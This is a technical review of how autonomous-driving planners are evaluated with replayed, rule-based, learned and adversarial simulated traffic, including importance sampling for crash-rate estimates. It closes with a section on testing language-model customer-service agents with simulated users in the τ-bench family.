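Nearly every planner scored lower with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. Planners that imitate human driving lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are and distorts the rankings. The distortion is modest at the top of the table, where the order stays the same, but large lower down, especially if replay is included. PlanTF is nine points ahead of the simple IDM planner under replay but five points behind it with SMART traffic.

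In the last row, the human drives identically in all three columns, so the fall from 94 to 76 can't reflect worse driving. The score falls because the other cars leave their recorded paths and the recorded human can't react to them. *WorldOcc* (2026) gives an example from another simulator, where a car following the human's recorded path completes the replayed clip but collides as soon as the traffic behaves differently. A planner that scores 77 in reacting traffic has therefore not necessarily matched a human driver.

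Some scores went up with SMART traffic, mainly in lane changes and turns. The IDM planner gained nine points in lane-change scenes. When both the planner and the traffic use IDM, neither accounts for vehicles in the next lane, so the traffic caused some of the planner's earlier failures.

The team also used Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes, on which CaRL beat PDM-Closed by 82 to 74. The set's compilers chose the scenes in which PDM-Closed did worst, so part of the gap comes from that selection. On Val14 the two are one point apart. In a stress test with lane changes in dense traffic, CaRL fell from 66 with IDM traffic to 29 with SMART traffic, and PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. The team infers that learned planners fail abruptly when conditions become too difficult. That may be right, but the test had only ten scenes at each traffic density.

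### A second replacement with different results

A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with another learned model, a diffusion model that refines random noise step by step into plausible movements. Only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react, and the others replay the recording. Both teams tested several of the same planners on Test14-hard.

| Planner | Hagedorn: IDM | Hagedorn: SMART | Peng: IDM | Peng: diffusion |
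|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| IDM as a planner | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two teams' scores agree to within about a point with IDM traffic but support opposite conclusions with learned traffic. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic and loses to it by more than 8 in diffusion traffic. Each team presents its traffic as more realistic than IDM and has measurements to support that.

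The human row suggests a reason. A recorded drive can score 86 only if the traffic stays close to the recording, and many of Peng and colleagues' vehicles are replaying it. Such traffic would favour planners that imitate the human's path. The scoring may also contribute. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) discusses both studies and points out that some parts of such scores use the human's recorded drive as their standard. These parts penalise a planner for driving differently, even if it drives well, and they also do so with plain IDM traffic. Changing the traffic then changes how many points a planner loses by differing from the human.

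*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in eight kinds of traffic. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed beat a planner trained by reinforcement learning 64 to 58 in IDM traffic but lost 48 to 52 in cautious traffic. The learned planner had trained by self-play, with copies of itself driving all the cars. In 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, it scored 59 among copies of itself and between 37 and 47 in every other kind of traffic.

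Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play planners overfit to the traffic they train with. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but the other four planners also scored higher among copies of the self-play planner than among IDM cars, so the copies may be easier to drive with. Cautious traffic was the hardest for four of the five planners. A planner gets no points unless it reaches its destination, so hesitant cars that block the road could be the cause.

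Researchers have not settled on a replacement for IDM. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports nuPlan scores with replay, IDM and SMART, while *GRID-Planner* (October 2026) still uses only replay and IDM, nuPlan's two original modes.

### How researchers measure realism

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, runs the Sim Agents Challenge to compare traffic models. Montali and colleagues define realistic agents as those whose behaviour matches the distribution of real behaviour. Collision rates alone would be an inadequate measure, because cars that never move have no collisions. Each model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users, 32 times per scene. The organisers then use those simulations to estimate how probable the real continuation was under the model.

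Estimating the probability of a whole scene is infeasible, so the score breaks the scene down into features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. Suppose a recorded car was travelling at 9.4 m/s after three seconds. If 16 of the 32 simulations give it a speed between 9 and 10 m/s, the model has assigned that outcome a probability of about one half. If every simulation gives it a speed of 6 m/s, the probability is close to zero. A weighted combination of the results for each feature gives a realism score between 0 and 1. The organisers change the formula every year, and the 2025 version added a measure of running red lights, so scores from different years are not comparable.

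On the 2025 test, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores of 0.40 for cars that keep their speed and direction, 0.70 for an established learned model called TrafficBots, and 0.71 for the paper's own model. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.755 for a version of SMART, 0.725 for self-play agents with a little human data, and 0.68 for self-play agents without any. SMART has the best score of these three, although it collides more often and completes fewer of its tasks.

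Hagedorn and colleagues cite a score of 0.76 for SMART, against 0.62 for IDM, as evidence that their traffic is realistic. But the challenge that produced these scores rates the spread of 32 random simulations, whereas their traffic always takes the most probable movement. If real drivers let another car merge 60% of the time, SMART would let it in every time under this rule, and could match the real share only by picking movements at random according to their probability. The team mentions varied traffic as a next step.

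### An unfamiliar driver

A more basic limitation is that each entrant's model also drives the car that would be under test, so the other vehicles encounter only driving that the model predicts. In a real test they encounter a planner, which may do things that no human in the recordings did.

Recordings can't show how people would respond if a planner slowed down somewhere unexpected. If drivers nearly always slow down at a junction, two traffic models can both make the following car slow down there for different reasons. One may have learned to brake when the gap shrinks, and the other to brake at junctions. Both match the recordings equally well, but only the first will brake when a planner slows down somewhere unexpected.

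Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *ReactSim-Bench*. They collected 2,636 nuPlan scenes and gave the tested car a new path in each, for example turning where the human went straight, changing lane or stopping. A planner proposed the paths, and the team filtered them with rules and checked them by hand. When the other vehicles replay the recording, at least one collides with the tested car in 83% of scenes. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that collide with the tested car through their own fault, and each model's average distance from the recorded paths when it drives every vehicle.

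| Traffic model | Distance from recording | Collisions, model drives the tested car | Collisions, tested car takes the new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

SMART's collisions rise more than elevenfold when it no longer controls the tested car. Part of the rise comes from the test's design, because the team chose paths that would cause conflicts and the tested car never gives way, whereas a real planner would usually brake too. The figures therefore probably overstate how often SMART cars would hit a planner in nuPlan. They still show that a good realism score is a poor guide to reactions, since MTR imitates the recordings worst of the four models but reacts about as well as SMART and far better than CTG.

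A setting that improves a traffic model's reactions can lower its realism score. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally react better when they update their plans more than once a second, because each plan then uses more recent information about the tested car. On Waymo's challenge, less frequent updates have given higher realism scores, because errors have fewer chances to build up.

Traffic that avoids collisions does not necessarily respond as human drivers would. Real drivers sometimes react late, and traffic that always reacts in time to prevent a crash would hide a planner's mistakes. *ReactDrive* (2026) generates video of traffic around a car, including reactions to manoeuvres the recorded driver never made. It relies on people to judge those reactions because there is no recording of the right response.

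### Comparing planners that meet different traffic

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a driving program with reacting traffic but tests it with replay, arguing that test results with reacting traffic would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the program's performance. The nuPlan results support this, since Diffusion Planner gained or lost several points depending on which traffic model controlled the other cars. Replay also makes debugging easy. If a collision disappears after a developer changes the planner, the other cars can't be the reason, because they did the same thing both times.

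Replay compares planners less exactly than it seems to, because it fixes the other cars' positions on the map but not their positions relative to the planner's own car, which are what matter to the planner. A planner that falls 10 m behind the recorded human driver's position has different gaps from then on and may miss an encounter. Two planners face the same situation only while both stay close to the recorded drive, which is also where replay is most trustworthy.

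Testing maneuvers that depend on cooperation requires reacting traffic. A planner merging into a busy lane needs another driver to make room. Replayed vehicles can't respond to the planner, so it can fail for attempting a merge that real drivers would have allowed. If the recording already contains a gap, the planner can pass without having to negotiate for one.

Reacting traffic need not make results harder to repeat. Repeated runs in CARLA often differ, but nuPlan's IDM traffic follows a formula. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) recomputed PDM-Closed's published scores and matched them to within 0.01 points, both with replay and with IDM traffic. As with the reactive pedestrian in the crossing example, the rule is the same for every planner, but the stimuli differ. The average score across a thousand scenes therefore measures how well each planner does in traffic of that kind,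 including the situations it creates.

The choice of traffic can therefore affect how planners rank. CaRL and PDM-Closed lead on Val14 with replay, IDM and SMART traffic, so their advantage over PlanTF there doesn't depend on any one of the three. Whether PDM-Closed is better than Diffusion Planner in difficult scenes does depend on the traffic, and nobody can settle that until someone shows which learned traffic responds to a planner more like real drivers would. Traffic that developers train to cause crashes is meant to find failures, not to represent ordinary drivers.

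## Adversarial traffic and the estimation of crash rates

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, a tester who simulates ordinary traffic may need hundreds of millions of miles to show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver, and almost all of those miles are uneventful. Many testers therefore use adversarial traffic, in which a program chooses the other road users' behaviour to make the system under test fail.

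Adversarial traffic produces crashes quickly, but the share of runs that end in a crash depends mostly on how strongly the traffic is designed to cause one. Estimating how often a failure would happen on a real road is a separate task from finding it, and requires knowing how unusual the traffic's behaviour was.

### Searching for any failure

Falsification is the search for a single run in which the system breaks a requirement. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common approach, which gives each run a number, called its robustness, that measures how far the run is from breaking the requirement. If the requirement is that two cars never touch, the robustness can be the smallest gap between them during the run. A program then searches for inputs that bring the robustness down to zero.

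*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that uses adaptive cruise control to follow another. The inputs are the lead car's acceleration and driving mode at 201 points in time. The program fixes all these values before the run starts, so the lead car does not react to the following car during the run, and the search can change the values only between runs. In the example run, the following car hits the lead car.

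One such run proves that the cruise control is unsafe, but it doesn't show whether a real driver would ever accelerate and brake in that pattern. A search that finds no such run doesn't prove that the cruise control is safe.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead of any failure. They developed the method for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, while the US aviation authority was still working on it. A reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each step, such as a gust of wind or a move by another vehicle. If $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance when the simulation is in state $s_t$, the program tries to solve

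$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \text{ being a failure.}$$

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the reward at each step is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The program also receives a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so it can learn whether it is getting closer to a failure.

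In an example with invented numbers, a car can crash in two ways. An oncoming driver may swerve into it at the last moment, with a probability of 1 in a million, or three independent mishaps may coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three mishaps together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, which makes them the more likely cause of a crash, so adaptive stress testing should report them rather than the swerve.

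The ACAS X software did not expose its internal state, so the testing program could not save a promising situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the program choose random seeds instead of disturbances. Replaying the same seeds from the start recreates the situation, and developers can use the final list of seeds to reproduce the failure. This works only if the simulator behaves identically each time, and CARLA often doesn't.

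An extension of the method compares two systems. The program runs a simulation of each in parallel and receives a reward when the new system fails and the old one does not. Developers can use this to find what a new version has made worse, without relying on old traces that no longer fit it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the earlier tree search, using less computation. The method still requires a known probability model, which many simulators don't provide. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), Moss, Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a model of the sensor errors to data from repeated simulations, then searched for likely failures under that model.

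Most of these studies tested simple driving programs, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the search program distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with a method that trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous runs so far.

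| How the test chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the error model | 2,000 | 0% | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions far more often than the diffusion model, but the collisions it found were much less likely to occur. Only adaptive stress testing explicitly searched for the most likely failure, but it uses reinforcement learning, which doesn't guarantee the best solution. Warner and colleagues also warn that it tends to settle on one pattern of failure, while the diffusion model found more varied ones.

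The percentages for the two search methods don't estimate the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 random runs do give some information about it, because they produced no collisions. If the rate under this error model were above 0.15%, the chance of at least one collision in those runs would have been more than 95%.

### Weighting each failure

A tester can estimate the natural failure rate from adversarial runs using importance sampling, which gives a failure less weight the more the test raised the probability of the behaviour that led to it. The test agents must choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the tester knows.

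Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Road users choose action $x_t$ with probability $p(x_t \mid h_t)$ in natural traffic and $q(x_t \mid h_t)$ in the test. The system under test then gives response $y_t$ with probability $S(y_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The weight of a run is its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid h_t)\, S(y_t \mid h_t, x_t)}{q(x_t \mid h_t)\, S(y_t \mid h_t, x_t)} = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid h_t)}{q(x_t \mid h_t)}.$$

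The system's terms cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know how the system makes its decisions or how likely any response was. The system may be a neural network, and its responses may be random. It only has to respond to a given history with the same probabilities whether natural or adversarial traffic produced that history. Randomness in the simulator cancels for the same reason.

The tester estimates the failure rate by adding the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the natural rate on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

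In an invented example, another car cuts in during 0.1% of natural encounters and 10% of test encounters. The system fails in 40 of 1,000 tests, always after a cut-in.

| Encounter | Natural share | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cut-in | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | 40 | 0.0004 |
| Without a cut-in | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 4%, but the estimated natural rate is $40 \times 0.01 / 1{,}000 = 0.0004$ per encounter, or one failure in 2,500. As a check, about 100 of the tests included a cut-in, and the system failed after 40% of them. Cut-ins occur in 0.1% of natural encounters, and 40% of 0.1% is also 0.0004.

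When an agent takes several actions that the test has made more likely, their weights multiply. If the test makes the car's first action 100 times as likely as it naturally is, and the sharp braking that follows ten times as likely, a failure after both actions has a weight of $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

The exaggeration greatly reduces the testing needed. A tester would need about 104,000 natural encounters to match the estimate's standard error of about 0.00006.

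Search methods can use the same weights if they record the probabilities with which they sample runs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that one way of steering a diffusion model towards failures is an exact form of importance sampling. The steering makes failures more frequent only if they score higher than other runs on the measure that guides the search.

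### Dense reinforcement learning

On a real road, each run contains many actions, which makes the weights unstable. If the ratio of $p$ to $q$ were 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the run's weight would be about 0.00003, and if the ratio were 1.1, the weight would be nearly 14,000. Feng and colleagues avoid most of this instability by changing as little of the traffic as possible. At any moment, only the vehicle that poses the greatest danger can depart from natural behaviour, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous move. For all other actions, $p$ equals $q$, so the ratio is 1.

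Crashes are so rare that such a network would learn almost nothing from ordinary training data. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, therefore removes every moment at which the surrounding cars' next move would hardly affect the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining moments together. In a trial where the network controlled the eight nearest cars and its only objective was to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task, while the dense version learned to cause more crashes, for example by having three cars box in the tested car.

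When the network is used to estimate the crash rate, its objective changes to making the estimate as precise as possible. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 adversarial runs, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million natural ones. After weighting, the two kinds of traffic gave matching crash rates, both overall and for individual crash types. To estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, the team needed 190 million natural runs but only 91,000 adversarial ones, about 2,100 times fewer.

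The gain is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold rise in crashes because the weights are unequal, so the adversarial runs needed about 290 crashes to reach that precision, while the natural runs needed about 30. The match between the weighted and natural rates is the strongest evidence for the method, since the team checked it with over 200 million natural simulations.

The team also tested a real car, running Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan with no other traffic. A simulator followed the car's position, moved virtual cars around it and added them to its camera images. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs.

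The upper end of the reported speed-up, 1,000 to 100,000 times, comes from the track tests. These used a simplified traffic model because even the accelerated test would otherwise have taken around 10,000 laps. In the simulations with traffic based on recorded driving, the speed-ups were between about 940 and 2,400 times.

### From the test track to a safety assessment

Some of the same researchers have since proposed an independent safety assessment based on the method. Its traffic comes from *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source simulator whose developers match its accident rates to real statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusts how often each kind of mistake happens until the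 simulated crashes resemble those in real records.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated drivers, close to the real rate of 3.00. They then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated its crash rate at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

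The laps used to estimate the frequency of failures also uncovered particular faults. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in certain relative positions, which a tester would be unlikely to script. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

However, Autoware crashed so often that it hardly needed an accelerated test. At its estimated crash rate, it would crash 30 times in about 10,000 miles of natural traffic, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would take 10 million miles to crash that many times. The team also gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out mistakes in recognising them.

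### What the weights cannot correct

Weighting works only if the test can produce every natural action that might lead to a failure. If the simulated cars never brake suddenly, the estimate leaves out failures that follow sudden braking, however many runs the tester makes.

Training can create such a gap. In dense reinforcement learning, the network is penalised for crashes with large weights because they make the estimate less precise. It can reduce the penalty by making those crashes less likely to occur in the test. Feng and colleagues saw this when the network learned from runs that it controlled itself, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training runs under a fixed rule that gave the most dangerous vehicle a 1% probability of making an adversarial move. They also kept the network's own probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%,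 so natural behaviour was always possible.

An action can also be possible in the test but too rare for a reliable estimate. In the cut-in example, one failure without a cut-in would add 0.0011 to the estimate, nearly three times as much as all 40 other failures combined. The test contained only 900 encounters without a cut-in. Even if none failed, the true failure rate in these encounters could plausibly be as high as 0.33%, eight times the estimated total. The small standard error doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it reflects only the failures that occurred.

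This problem matters more for self-driving cars than for human drivers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test that focuses on dangerous behaviour may include few of the situations where most of these crashes happen. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar imbalance in an established search method, which produced too few of some common kinds of failure and too many of a rare one.

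*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a fixed share $\epsilon$ of its starting situations from natural traffic. No run's weight can then exceed $1/\epsilon$, or 10 if the share is 10%. This keeps a single run from dominating the estimate, but the tester still needs enough natural runs to see ordinary failures. The limit holds only if the choice to draw from natural traffic is made once per run. If it is made separately at each of ten steps, with the same 10% share, the limit rises to $10^{10}$.

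An incorrect model of natural driving is harder to detect. If real drivers cut in during 0.2% of encounters instead of the assumed 0.1%, the correct estimate is 0.0008, but the test results don't show the error. The weights are multiplied together, so their errors are too. A model that underestimates the probability of each of two successive actions by half gives an estimate that is a quarter of the correct value. The learned traffic models in the previous section disagreed enough to reverse the ranking of planners, and they would presumably give different crash rates too.

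Matching real crash statistics helps only partly. Liu and colleagues adjusted their simulated drivers' mistakes to fit the crash data, so the close agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Like recorded traffic, those data also can't show how people would react to a self-driving car's unusual moves. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crashes more directly, retrieving ones that resemble the current scene to guide simulated traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises adversarial traffic for departing from natural driving. Both should make failures more believable, but neither by itself produces a crash rate.

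Agents that adapt between runs need separate weights for each stage of the test. Yang and colleagues start with a program that predicts where a stand-in for the system would fail, then retrain it on the real system's results. Suppose the cut-in test adapts halfway, so that cut-ins occur in 10% of the first 500 runs and 50% of the next 500. With the same 40% failure rate after cut-ins, there are 20 failures in the first half and 100 in the second. The later failures weigh only 0.002 each, so the estimate is again

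$$\frac{20 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0004.$$

If the tester used the old weight of 0.01 throughout, the result would be three times too high. The tester should also decide the number of runs in advance, since stopping when the estimate looks good biases the estimate. The system must stay the same throughout, because if the car learns between runs or developers repair it halfway through, the estimate mixes the failure rates of different systems.

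### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

Lee and colleagues point out that an adversary allowed to do anything can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve. Searching for likely failures makes such cases less prominent but doesn't exclude them, and such a crash isn't evidence of a fault in the tested car.

Unavoidable crashes belong in an estimate of how often the car will crash, particularly for a comparison with human drivers, whose crash rate also includes them. But they can obscure differences between versions. Suppose 30 of the 40 failures in the cut-in example were unavoidable. A new version that prevents half of the other 10 would reduce the estimated rate only from 0.0004 to 0.00035. A tester who wants to measure that improvement should report avoidable crashes separately.

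Nearly every collision becomes unavoidable at some point, so deciding whether a crash was avoidable requires considering when the danger began. Warner and colleagues counted four of the diffusion model's nine truck collisions as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the truck's limit. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 s before impact. If it passed the limit because another vehicle suddenly moved in front, the truck could not have avoided the collision. If it rose gradually while the truck failed to brake, a better planner would have reacted earlier.

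Liu and colleagues address this with a separate test of basic skills. They exclude cases where a collision is unavoidable or the necessary manoeuvre exceeds physical limits. For cut-ins, they set the boundary using the hardest braking in 11,701 recorded human examples. In Part II, Autoware passed the test for 6 of 14 skills. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and the filtering rules out an impossible task as the explanation.

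The filter works less well for whole journeys, because a car may be partly responsible for getting into a position where it can't avoid a crash. A car that stays in another driver's blind spot makes a sudden cut-in more likely, and Liu and colleagues count staying out of blind spots as part of driving safely. In one of their track tests, a virtual car ran a red light and Autoware braked but still hit it. The team argues that a more cautious manoeuvre could have prevented the crash, although Autoware had the right of way.

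Running a second system against the same disturbances can help show whether a crash was avoidable. If the second system avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable, but if both systems crash, they may have the same weakness.

Unavoidable crashes are also poor training material. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trained driving programs with adversarial traffic and got better results when the traffic created only situations in which the car could avoid a crash. With unrestricted attacks, the program needed more than 950,000 training steps to reach the target level of safety.

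## Language-model agents tested by simulated users and auditors

The test agents described so far move cars, pedestrians and obstacles. An agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, answers messages and calls tools, which are functions that look up or change something outside the conversation, such as a customer's order. Testing it requires a test agent that can hold a conversation. Because "agent" here means the system under test, testers call their test agents simulated users when they pursue a customer's task and auditors when they probe for unwanted behaviour.

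A fixed dialogue stops making sense after the agent's first reply. Suppose the customer's first line is "I want to return the lamp I ordered". One agent asks for the order number, another asks for a name and postcode, and a third points out that the order contained two lamps. If the customer's scripted second line is "Yes, please go ahead", it doesn't answer any of them. As with the pedestrian timings in the crossing example, preparing for every possible reply would take far too many scripts, so testers have a second language model write the customer's messages during the run.

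### One conversation in the τ-bench family

The software company Sierra released *τ-bench* (2024) to test customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. In a sequel, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated user tools as well, because people who call technical support have to do things on their own devices. A run about a faulty phone goes like this:

1. A program puts a simulated phone into a faulty state, for example by switching on airplane mode.
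2. The user model receives a written scenario, sometimes with a personality, and functions for reading and changing the phone's settings. The agent receives the phone company's rules and functions for its customer database. Neither receives the other's instructions.
3. The user model reports the problem, for example that mobile data doesn't work.
4. The agent might ask whether airplane mode is on. The user model calls the function that reads the phone's status and writes its next message from the result.
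5. The two take turns until the conversation ends.
6. A program checks whether the phone now has service. No model or person judges the conversation.

In the airline and retail tasks, the program compares the final database with the one the task's author expected, and searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed.

Barres and colleagues also ran the phone tasks without a user, giving the agent a written ticket and control of all the tools. The success rate was 18 percentage points higher for one model and 25 points higher for another. So a good part of the difficulty comes from having to work through a user, which a test without one would not measure.

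Sierra released the newest version, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026, adding banking tasks and telephone calls. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across the four text domains. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) wrote part of the simulated user's strategy for the banking tasks as explicit rules. If the agent asks for a shipping preference, the user requests express delivery. If the agent freezes all three of the user's debit cards, the user reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. A language model generates the user's behavior wherever the rules don't apply.

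### Succeeding every time

A company that puts an agent in front of customers wants it to handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this, written pass^k, which is the probability that $k$ independent trials of a task all succeed. If a tester has run a task $n$ times with $c$ successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ trials, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials, the success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to pick 4 trials, and 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimated chance that 4 trials all succeed is 15/70, or about 21%. The benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over all tasks.

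Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut overestimates reliability on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Programming benchmarks use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds. Here pass@4 would be 100%, since only two of the eight trials failed.

In the banking tasks, the best agent that Shi and colleagues tested succeeded in 25.5% of single trials, and no agent succeeded in all four trials on more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, an agent would succeed in all four trials on about 0.4% of tasks. The agents must therefore succeed nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Barres reported in May 2026 that the best single-trial score had reached 37.4%.

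Barres and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a language model choose its most probable next word. The agents' scores still fell as $k$ rose, so repeated trials of the same task sometimes ended differently.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

The program that checks the final database can't detect whether the agent or the simulated user caused a failure. If the simulated user asks to return the wrong item and the agent does so, the agent is marked as failing. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated user.

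| Domain | Conversations | User errors of any kind | User errors that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The telecom user makes fewer mistakes, which Barres and colleagues credit to the simulated phone. A user model that reads the phone's actual status has less to make up. The fall in total errors is convincing, but the drop from six impossible tasks in 50 to three could be chance.

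Because 13% of the airline conversations are impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 87%. The agent tested, GPT-4.1, scored 56% on the airline tasks. If it failed every impossible conversation, it succeeded in about 64% of the others. The effect on pass^k can be larger, because a task counts as passed only if all k trials succeed. A perfect agent would pass all four trials on $0.87^4$, or 57%, of tasks if the impossible conversations fall at random, and on 87% if they always fall on the same tasks.

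In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) instead examined 45 failed retail conversations with simulated users. They attributed 40% of the failures to the user alone and 49% to the agent alone. About a third of their runs failed when GPT-4o played the user, so user errors alone would have caused roughly 13% of all runs to fail. That matches the review by Barres and colleagues, although the 45 failures came from a different mix of tasks.

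Of 45 failed conversations with real people, 62% were the fault of the people alone, so a simulated user who never makes mistakes would be unrealistic. But these people were acting out written instructions, and somebody with a real parcel to return is less likely to forget what was in it. Testers need to separate errors an agent should cope with, such as a customer being vague or impatient, from errors that invalidate the test. If the simulated user asks for something the task didn't intend, the expected database no longer fits the request, so the verdict is meaningless.

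The tasks contain mistakes too. For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions in the older tasks after outside audits, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out faulty airline tasks. Scores from before and after such corrections aren't comparable.

### Simulated users compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far of human and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the simulated user's place on all 165 airline and retail tasks of the original benchmark, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

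The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulated users tended to give all their information at once and to complain less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

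With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, success rates were lower than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task's instructions, not to greater realism, so a lower success rate doesn't by itself mean a more lifelike user. When they told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to the human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

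Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but the rates differed more at individual levels of simulated success. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

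Some of the first gap is a selection effect, because an agent would probably succeed occasionally in further simulated runs of a task picked because it had failed all five. This effect doesn't explain the second gap, but each level had only three tasks.

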